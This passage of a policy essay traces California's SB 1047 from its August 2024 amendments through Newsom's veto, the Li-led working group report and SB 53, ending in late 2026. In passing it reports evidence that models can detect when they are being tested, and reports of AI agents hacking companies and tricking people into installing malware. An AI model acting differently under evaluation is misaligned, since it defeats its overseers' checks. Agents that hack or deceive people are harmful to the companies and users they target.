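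Under other August amendments, developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, only to record them before release. But the amendments also expanded developers' responsibility by narrowing the exclusion for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably access. Calvin gave the example of a model that combined obscure virology papers to help someone release a bioweapon, which would now clearly count as a critical harm.

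### What the amendments could not fix

Ng had discussed the bill with Wiener before these changes. In July he told Goldman that Wiener "didn't say much during our call" and that the amendments so far had not been responsive. In TIME he acknowledged that removing the perjury penalty and adding dollar thresholds made the bill "less bad", but he still wanted a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from other opponents, likewise says that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse."

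Satisfying this objection would have meant turning SB 1047 into a different bill. But California could regulate both models and uses. Wiener told Goldman that other state bills dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and said, "You can't do everything in one bill." Lessig compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods. To justify a veto, Ng needed to show that regulating models would do more harm than good, not just that harmful uses also needed attention.

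### Ng's business interests

The note about Ng at the end of his TIME article listed several of his companies, including AI Fund, but not his seat on Amazon's board, which was announced in April 2024 (Associated Press, *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors*, 2024). *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, the issue of The Batch that carried his July letter, disclosed the seat in a news item about Amazon, not beside the letter.

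According to Lovely, Amazon belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Lovely criticized Li's connection to Andreessen Horowitz but did not mention Ng. Critics do not appear to have raised Ng's interests publicly, and he does not appear to have discussed them in connection with the bill.

Ng questioned the motives of some companies with proprietary models, writing in TIME that they had "lobbied intensely" for regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. He gave no evidence that this had happened with SB 1047. Lovely reported in mid-August that none of the major AI companies supported the bill and that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic came closest to supporting it, concluding after the amendments that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs.

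## The governor's veto and the law that followed

Nine Democratic members of Congress from California publicly opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Their letters and statements are the best evidence of how the Stanford critics' arguments reached politicians.

### The members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, the day after Li's article appeared. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she made two arguments that Li had already made. She argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models" because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off.

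Lofgren did not cite Li, however. For her claim that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, she cited a paper that she attributed to Stanford. Its first author was Sayash Kapoor, one of the two researchers Ng had credited with the idea that safety is a property of applications. She also cited a July 2024 report in which a federal agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Her letter was footnoted and sent only one day after Li's article, so work on it may well have begun before the article appeared.

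On August 11, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their possession. He called the bill "clear" on this point, but the July text was unclear.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill. The others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Lovely reported in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that their letter prominently cited Li's article.

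Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, followed on August 16, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*). According to Lovely, Pelosi also cited Li's article and described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", and neither Pelosi nor the eight members mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's start-up. Pelosi may have had a political interest of her own, since Wiener was considering a run for her seat in Congress and might have faced her daughter in the race.

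After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas. They praised the changes and did not repeat the complaint about kill switches, but they still opposed the bill. They argued that it would push developers toward closed models, and that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing a model that Californians could then download. This letter did not cite Li either, but it cited a paper disputing claims that language models gain abilities in sudden jumps, co-authored by Sanmi Koyejo, another member of the lab's faculty.

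Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, accused the members of echoing industry talking points. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi added that Congress could override California's law whenever it passed one of its own.

### Did the Stanford critics cause the veto?

Ng thought Li had helped. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, his letter after the veto, he thanked "Fei-Fei Li and Stanford's HAI, who connected with politicians." Pelosi's statement supports his view, at least regarding Li's influence on members of Congress. But Ng also thanked investors, open-source advocates and the head of Y Combinator, and he did not say which politicians Li or HAI had spoken to.

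Newsom did not name Li, Ng or any member of Congress in his veto message. He had his own reasons to be wary of the bill. In September he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that signing "the wrong bills" could badly damage California's competitiveness, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). His administration had also worked with Stanford and Berkeley since he issued an executive order on AI in 2023, so Li did not need to go through Congress to reach him.

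In her first letter, Lofgren supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom's veto message used the same words about federal guidance on AI. His staff may have taken them from the congressional correspondence, or Newsom and Lofgren may both have used a stock phrase. Even if the phrase came from Lofgren, she used it in her argument about evidence, not in the arguments about open models that she shared with Li.

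### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) first objected to the bill's threshold, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security." Li had also criticized the threshold, calling it arbitrary, but she worried about regulating too much.

Newsom also argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. There was some evidence for this. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). But this is an argument for a broader law, which neither Li nor Ng wanted. Lovely asked why the risks from both kinds of model were a reason to regulate neither.

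Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This closely resembles Ng's argument that safety depends on the application, and is no more convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Newsom added that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties did cover the whole model, but a developer would not have needed a separate safety protocol for each function.

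Finally, he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning a study of how AI capabilities were developing. Lofgren had made the lack of evidence central to her opposition. Li had put her name to a similar argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, and Ng had complained of hypothetical harms.

Newsom's veto message included neither of Li's two main arguments. He credited California's research and education institutions for part of its lead in AI, but did not claim that the bill would harm them, and he did not mention open models. He also left out Ng's complaints about vague standards and liability for misuse.

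Newsom was closer to Wiener than to Ng on the need for regulation. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for "proactive guardrails" and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted." He had signed 17 bills on AI in the previous month, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Some dealt with deepfakes and watermarking, which Li or Ng had wanted lawmakers to address.

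### Reactions to the veto

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations." In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and he regretted that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still amend the text.

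Ng's letter opened with "We won!" He quoted Newsom's remarks on evidence with approval but left out the governor's call for guardrails. Lofgren also praised the veto, though she wanted the federal government to handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* listed Li's warning about open source among the campaign's false claims, although the bill's July text gave her warning some basis.

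Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sent a letter asking members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 to pass the parts they had said they liked, such as its whistleblower protections. MacKenzie described the letter in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead an effort to develop "workable guardrails", with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li had vocally opposed the bill.

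The group drew on both sides of the dispute. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed its draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, the other researcher whose ideas Ng had used. Its senior advisers included Percy Liang of the lab and Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. They did not argue for or against any particular legislation, but they did argue that the evidence for good policy can include predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The March draft had already urged lawmakers to anticipate future risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses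 need for AI regulations* (2025).

They also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. There was also new evidence that models could often detect when someone was testing them, so tests might underestimate the harm the models could do.

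This emphasis differed from that of Li's op-ed, which complained about bias and deepfakes. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the evidence for those harms was well established, while the evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was still "unclear but growing." But they concentrated on frontier models, the subject of SB 1047, and did not try to cover every kind of misuse. They shared some of Ng's concern with context, observing that a knife's safety changes when it is on a playground.

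"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" was more accepting of thresholds than Li had been. It called them "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to choose measures that fit the purpose of a rule and to replace those that stopped working. DeepSeek's R1 had recently shown that developers needed less computing power than before to reach a given level of performance, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would become a worse guide to performance over time.

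Their main proposal was transparency, on the principle of "trust but verify." Developers would publish how they obtained data, tested models and managed safety. Whistleblower protections and outside evaluations would help others check those claims, and a reporting system would collect evidence of harm after release. They also favored legal protection for outside evaluators, which could help university researchers more directly than anything in SB 1047 except CalCompute. The report's eight opening principles do not mention open-weight models, which had been central to Li's op-ed, or developers' liability for harm.

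### SB 53

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to "critical safety incidents."

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; full duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
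| Safety plan | Written and published, with redactions | Written and published, with redactions |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
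| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| CalCompute | Planned, without funding | Planned, without funding |

SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*. The Attorney General can penalize a large developer for failing to publish a safety framework, breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it. But a company that honestly describes weak precautions and follows them has complied with that part of the law. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the "severe consequences for bad actors" that Newsom called for in 2024.

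Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The theft of a model's weights now counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The working group had treated outside evaluation as a key tool, but SB 53 requires large developers only to explain how they use it.

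These changes met most of the Stanford critics' practical objections. A developer can release a model's weights without having to judge whether the risk is unreasonable, although a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment. The law's cybersecurity provision concerns "unreleased model weights", so it does not discourage open releases. SB 53 did not meet Ng's objection of principle, because it still regulates models rather than their uses.

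SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's objections to SB 1047 either. Its main threshold is the same number of operations as SB 1047's, and it leaves out small, specialized models. Coverage does not depend on where a model is deployed. If Newsom still held the views in his veto message, he evidently found these flaws tolerable in a law that mostly required disclosure.

The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies from the law's full duties, but it may not spare large universities. The committee's account of the bill lists no exemption for academic institutions, and Stanford's annual revenue is far above the threshold. If Stanford trained a model above the law's compute threshold, it would apparently have the same duties as a large AI company. Those duties are much lighter than the ones SB 1047 would have imposed.

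Clark Barrett, a research professor of computer science at Stanford, called SB 53 "a positive step" toward balancing "progress and prudence." In its press release, Wiener's office identified Barrett as co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety and did not mention the Stanford AI Lab, so his statement is not clear evidence that the lab's faculty supported the bill. Anthropic also supported it. CalChamber, which had welcomed Li's opposition to SB 1047, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it.

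### After SB 53 took effect

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the state has so far published little about how it is working. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must send the legislature its first anonymized summary of them by January 1, 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports and the plan for CalCompute are due by the same date.

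SB 53 is also a poor test of the predictions Li and the academic critics made in 2024. They expected companies to withhold open models because of SB 1047's liability and shutdown provisions, and SB 53 has neither. Even if companies have kept releasing open models since January 2026, they might not have done so under SB 1047.

Wiener soon asked for more than disclosure. In September 2026 he joined the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois and called on AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with independent checks. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they did not want it to replace government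 action.

Lofgren and Eshoo argued in 2024 that California should leave the subject of SB 1047 to Congress. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. More than 130 organizations asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. By December 4, 2026, there were three major federal proposals to regulate frontier AI, including Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.
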